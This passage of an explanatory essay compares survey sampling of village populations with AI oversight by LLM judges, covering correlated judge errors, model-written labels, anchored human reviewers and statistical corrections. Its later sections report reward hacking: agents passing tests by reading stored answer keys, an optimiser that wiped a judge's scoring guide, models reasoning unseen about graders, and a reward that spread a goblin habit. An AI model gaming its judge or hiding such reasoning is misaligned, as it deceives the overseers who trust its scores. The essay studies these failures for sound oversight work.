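If solar lamps made the predictions 12 points too high everywhere, measuring 25 villages would probably be enough to detect the error. If the lamps reached only one village in ten, the average bias would be 1.2 points, and the office would need to measure about 860 villages to detect it. Small random samples are much better at finding widespread errors than errors that affect only a few villages.

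Papua New Guinea's population estimate had the first kind of error. It was about 25 percent above the later census count after allowing for growth, or roughly 73 people too many per census unit. If the model's errors in individual units had a standard deviation of 300 people, about the population of an average unit, a careful recount of some 130 units chosen at random from all 32,100 would probably have revealed the problem before the government published the estimate. Reaching remote villages is expensive, but recounting 130 units would still have cost far less than a census. The recount would not have shown which provinces had the largest errors.

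An office can therefore choose its sample size based on the decision that depends on the figure. If an average error of 3 points would change how it divides money, a random sample of 100 villages is slightly too small and 25 is far too few. With 25, the survey would usually find no significant difference from the model even if the model were off by 3 points, and officials might take this as confirmation that the model is accurate. If the money goes to separate districts, the same calculation applies to each district, and most national surveys are already too small for that.

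## Is AI oversight with AI-generated labels the same problem?

AI developers also have more to measure than people can get to, because somebody has to read a chatbot's answers to judge whether they are good, and chatbots write far more than anyone can read. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed having a language model do the grading, because human ratings took too much money and work. This LLM judge is given a question and either scores one answer or picks the better of two.

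Developers now use model-written labels at three stages. In training, an AI judge's verdicts can serve as the reward, so the model learns to write what the judge scores highly. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, also lists filtering synthetic training data among the uses of such verdicts.

In the second stage, evaluation, Anthropic tests its models with an automated behavioral audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, an investigator model puts the tested model through 2,300 simulated sessions based on handwritten scenarios, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date is a result of this audit. Anthropic also reports a slight regression for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

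The third stage is everyday use. Claude Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with added classifiers, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In the previous version, queries flagged by the cyber and biology safeguards went to an older model. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5 percent of interactions, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

| | What people would measure | What replaces it | Who notices an error |
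|---|---|---|---|
| Village population | The people in each house | A prediction from roof area | Enumerators, if they reach the village |
| AI training | Human ratings of answers | A judge's scores | Staff or users, once the model has picked up a bad habit |
| AI evaluation | Experts' reading of transcripts | A judge's scores | An expert who rereads a sample |
| AI in use | Investigators' review of conversations | A classifier's flags | The user, after a false alarm; perhaps nobody, after a miss |

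Developers sometimes acknowledge that a result is an estimate. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign, and the model's score fell in the range for a harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

An LLM judge has an advantage over a satellite model because it reads the answer it grades and can respond to anything unusual in it, whereas a map based on roofs doesn't change when people leave. But the judge responds only to what is in the text. If a chatbot fluently gives the wrong dose of a drug, a judge that can't identify the right dose will probably score the answer as highly as a correct one.

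### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge is most useful where its mistakes differ from those of the model it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the overlap with a score they call CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions, taking into account the probability each gives to every option. Two accurate models agree most of the time anyway, so the formula subtracts c_exp, the agreement expected if their mistakes were unrelated. With k options per question, and with p₁ and p₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option,

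c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

Two models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3 percent by chance. If they agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A κ of zero would mean their mistakes are unrelated.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity (κ) and the marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because a model that resembles a good judge is usually good too. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, and they tended to be weaker for larger judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent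 of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was the more accurate model on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 percent.

They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, even when the models come from different developers. Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, since good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The study used models from early 2025 and earlier, and it doesn't establish what causes the correlation. But *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the errors of different language models as often highly correlated.

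Shared mistakes limit what a panel of judges can achieve. If every judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the error of the average of k judges has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

If the errors of AI judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten judges still leaves 55 percent of the error variance of a single judge, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 50 percent. Two population maps fitted to the same old census have the same weakness, because their errors are also correlated.

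Some biases are easier to remove. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) asks a judge to criticise its first verdict for one particular bias, such as a preference for long answers, and then to grade again. For the open model Gemma 4 26B, accuracy on tests of that bias rose from 0.764 to 0.916. This method helps with biases that someone has already identified, but it is unlikely to help when the judge and the model have learned the same false fact.

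Even a judge that does well overall may be poor at the comparisons developers need. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that judges' ratings correlated poorly with human ratings whenever the compared models were close in ability, as two versions of one model usually are.

### Reference labels that a model wrote

The usual way to check an AI judge is to compare its scores with human labels, but some of those labels may come from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories used to test it. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. For 72 percent of the benchmark, agreement with the reference labels is therefore agreement with another model. The 0.3-point figure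 may also understate that model's error on the 39 directories, because it was measured on the same 15 used for tuning.

Wahi acknowledges that the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark. The paper's nine other test suites, on contracts and compliance, rely on human reviewers' decisions or on written criteria. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies what a judge has to see to spot an error, also discloses that some of its measurements include model annotation and that no human audited its scoring decisions. Many users of judges are less careful, and most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or correct it by rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

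Labels from a model are especially misleading when they are used to test a better model. Say a judge model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge's answers are the answer key, a model loses a mark each time it is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, although B got more questions right.

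| | Correct answers | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking always reverses in this way when every tested model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models miss some questions that the judge gets right. When the researchers scored ten leading models against the answers of Llama-3-70B, which is 79 percent accurate on that test, the ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

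### People who have seen the AI's answer

Human review corrects an AI judge only if the reviewers form their own view. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias* (2025) with 192 people, who each answered four hard questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question an AI model whose answer was right three times out of four, and they knew it was usually but not always right. On their own they got 55 percent right. After talking to the model they got 71 percent, less than the 75 percent they would have got by accepting its answer every time.

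Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

In a second study, which allowed much more time, 106 paid freelancers saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They were right 74 percent of the time, or 73 percent when the model also suggested what to look up. The model alone was again right 75 percent of the time. Research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. If a company followed this procedure and reported that "human experts confirmed the judge's labels," it would have learned little about the judge's errors.

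In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the participants had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

The freelancers were not specialists, who might have been better at resisting the wrong answers. Still, a simple precaution is to have reviewers label each item without seeing the AI's answer, as the people who checked the crop map in Maine did. This doesn't help when the reviewers can't answer the question themselves.

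### How many human labels can a judge save?

Developers can correct an AI judge's average score by prediction-powered inference if they have independent human labels for a random sample, just as a statistical office corrects a map. The number of human labels this saves again depends on R-squared, which here is the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 when each answer is either right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate at grading than the tested model is at answering. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it produces.

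An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge also grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 correct ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, and half of the 200 it rejects are correct. The variance is zero among the accepted answers and 0.25 among the rejected ones, so the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Without the judge it was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The developer therefore still needs 0.05/0.09 = 56 percent of the human labels it would need without the judge, and this share approaches 50 percent as the model and the judge improve together.

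Agreement with humans is a poor guide to a judge's value, because a judge that accepts every answer would also grade 900 correctly but save nothing.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on two popular benchmarks, using a model as a judge could reduce the number of labels needed by less than half, often much less, except when leading models graded a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The limit on this reduction is also higher when grading is easier than answering. For instance, a judge that makes only half as many mistakes as the model it grades could in theory cut the labels needed to a quarter.

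Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found even smaller savings with newer models. They use human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts correct answers, s, and how often it accepts wrong ones, α. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the model's true accuracy is

(q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of a model's correct answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. If the judge accepts 88 percent overall, the model's accuracy is (0.88 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 0.28/0.35, or 80 percent. The judge is right 84 percent of the time, but dividing by 0.35 nearly triples any error in the numerator. By their formula, a developer would need almost four times as many human labels to calibrate the judge as to check a random sample of answers directly.

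Prediction-powered inference with an adjustable weight reduced the number of human labels needed for only six of 56 pairs of a judge and a tested model on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and for none on a harder benchmark with images. The largest reduction came when GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where checking answers directly would have taken 1.45 times as many human labels. These results are partly due to the method, which can give very little weight to a poor judge's grades.

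Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same arithmetic to plan studies. A study that would need 200 human reviews without a judge needs only 65 if a judge rates 2,000 items and its ratings predict human ones with an R-squared of 0.7. However many items the judge rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human reviews. With an R-squared of 0.5, the highest value the limit allows for a judge no better than the model, the same study would need about 105. Judges often rate some kinds of item more accurately than others, so Kim also suggests sending more of the difficult kinds to people. In the examples, this reduced the number of human reviews by up to another 13 percent.

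Developers often watch results arrive and stop an audit when the estimate looks precise enough. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the sample size was fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues provide intervals that remain valid whenever the audit stops. Their method also directs human labels to the answers that are hardest to predict, much as a statistical office can target its village visits. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best existing method needed about 1,100. A random sample of fixed size would need at most about 385 for an ordinary interval of that width, so being able to stop at any time more than doubled the number of labels needed.

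Researchers who skip the correction risk false findings even when an LLM judge agrees closely with human raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which a judge had "substantial agreement" with human raters and still produced a false but statistically significant finding. In the paper's simulations, false findings were most common when agreement was almost perfect, for many measures of agreement. One likely reason is that such a judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one of the compared systems looks statistically significant.

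### A model can adapt to its judge

Training an AI model with a judge's scores as the reward repeatedly adjusts the model to produce outputs that score higher. Nobody repeatedly alters a village to raise a population model's estimate, though villagers may overstate the size of their households when bednets depend on it.

This makes rare errors much more important. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks to nonsense. Such answers barely affect the judge's average, and an audit of 100 random answers has only a 10 percent chance of including one. But if training generates 1,000 attempts and rewards the highest-scoring one, there is a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one attempt contains the phrase. After enough rounds, the model may use it all the time. An audit done before training would then be useless for estimating the judge's current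 errors, so the random sample has to come from the model's current answers.

Wahi observed several failures of this kind while using one language model to improve the instructions of others. In one case, the optimiser replaced the code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each one. The average error still fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because the human ratings averaged close to 3. This is an extreme form of shrinkage, in which a constant guess near the average has a lower error than a judge that reads the code. In another case, AI agents passed every test by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was 68 percent.

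A flawed reward can also keep affecting models after it is removed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and goblins became more frequent again. Employees spotted the goblins at once because they are conspicuous, but a slight tendency to overstate confidence would be much harder to notice.

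Models may also reason about the grader. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 reasons about being graded at significant rates, and that some of this reasoning does not appear in text a reader could check. OpenAI has developed a test of whether a model serves the grader or the user. The researchers give the model a belief about what the grader rewards, such as a particular way of writing loops, and then make the grader's preference conflict with the user's. Without the conflict, they couldn't tell whether the model was pleasing the grader or had concluded that users like that style too.

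The graded system also writes much of what the judge reads. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, varying only the account of how carefully an assistant had supposedly done its work. On average, the checkers caught at least 99 percent of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible checker rejected 58 percent of correct recommendations when there was no account and 96 percent when there was a very detailed one. Results for the two leading models in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed. The checkers could always see the customer review that exposed each error, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model hides its mistakes.

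### Proofs, programs and matters of opinion

Some AI tasks, unlike counting a village, are much easier to check than to do. A proof-checking program tests every step of a formal proof, so a wrong step fails however convincing it sounds, and the program doesn't share the mistakes of the model that wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Wahi also uses mechanical checks, though simpler ones, and lets them overrule the language model's approval but never the reverse. He also plants test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

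Other tasks have no exact answer. A village has a definite number of residents even if nobody knows it, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a reply was tactful without either being wrong. Kim's method uses human ratings as the standard, so it estimates what human raters would have said. That may be all there is to know about tact, but raters can be wrong about a legal argument.

Many questions about misconduct can be answered only partly from records. A reviewer can check the logs to see whether a model deleted a file it was told to leave alone, but has to judge whether it meant to deceive the user.

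### Students that outperform their labels

The most hopeful evidence comes from training on imperfect labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models could become more accurate than the weak ones, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. Goel and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks.

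| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

Training on the weak labels produced about two-thirds of the improvement that training on correct labels did. One explanation is that the student already has much of the relevant knowledge and learns only the task from the labels. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9 percent of the time. The teacher also contributed some knowledge, since on questions that it got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2 percent of the time.

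Student models improved more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy between student and teacher. The crop map in Maine improved on its labels for a similar reason. If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, this benefit will shrink.

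These experiments trained students to reproduce fixed labels and did not reward them for finding answers that the teacher would score highly. They therefore provide little evidence about how reliably a weak judge can score a strong model that is trained to get high scores from it. The researchers could tell that the students had outperformed their teachers because all 15 tasks came with correct answers. Where people can't work out the correct answers, a student's disagreement with its teacher could be an improvement or a new error.
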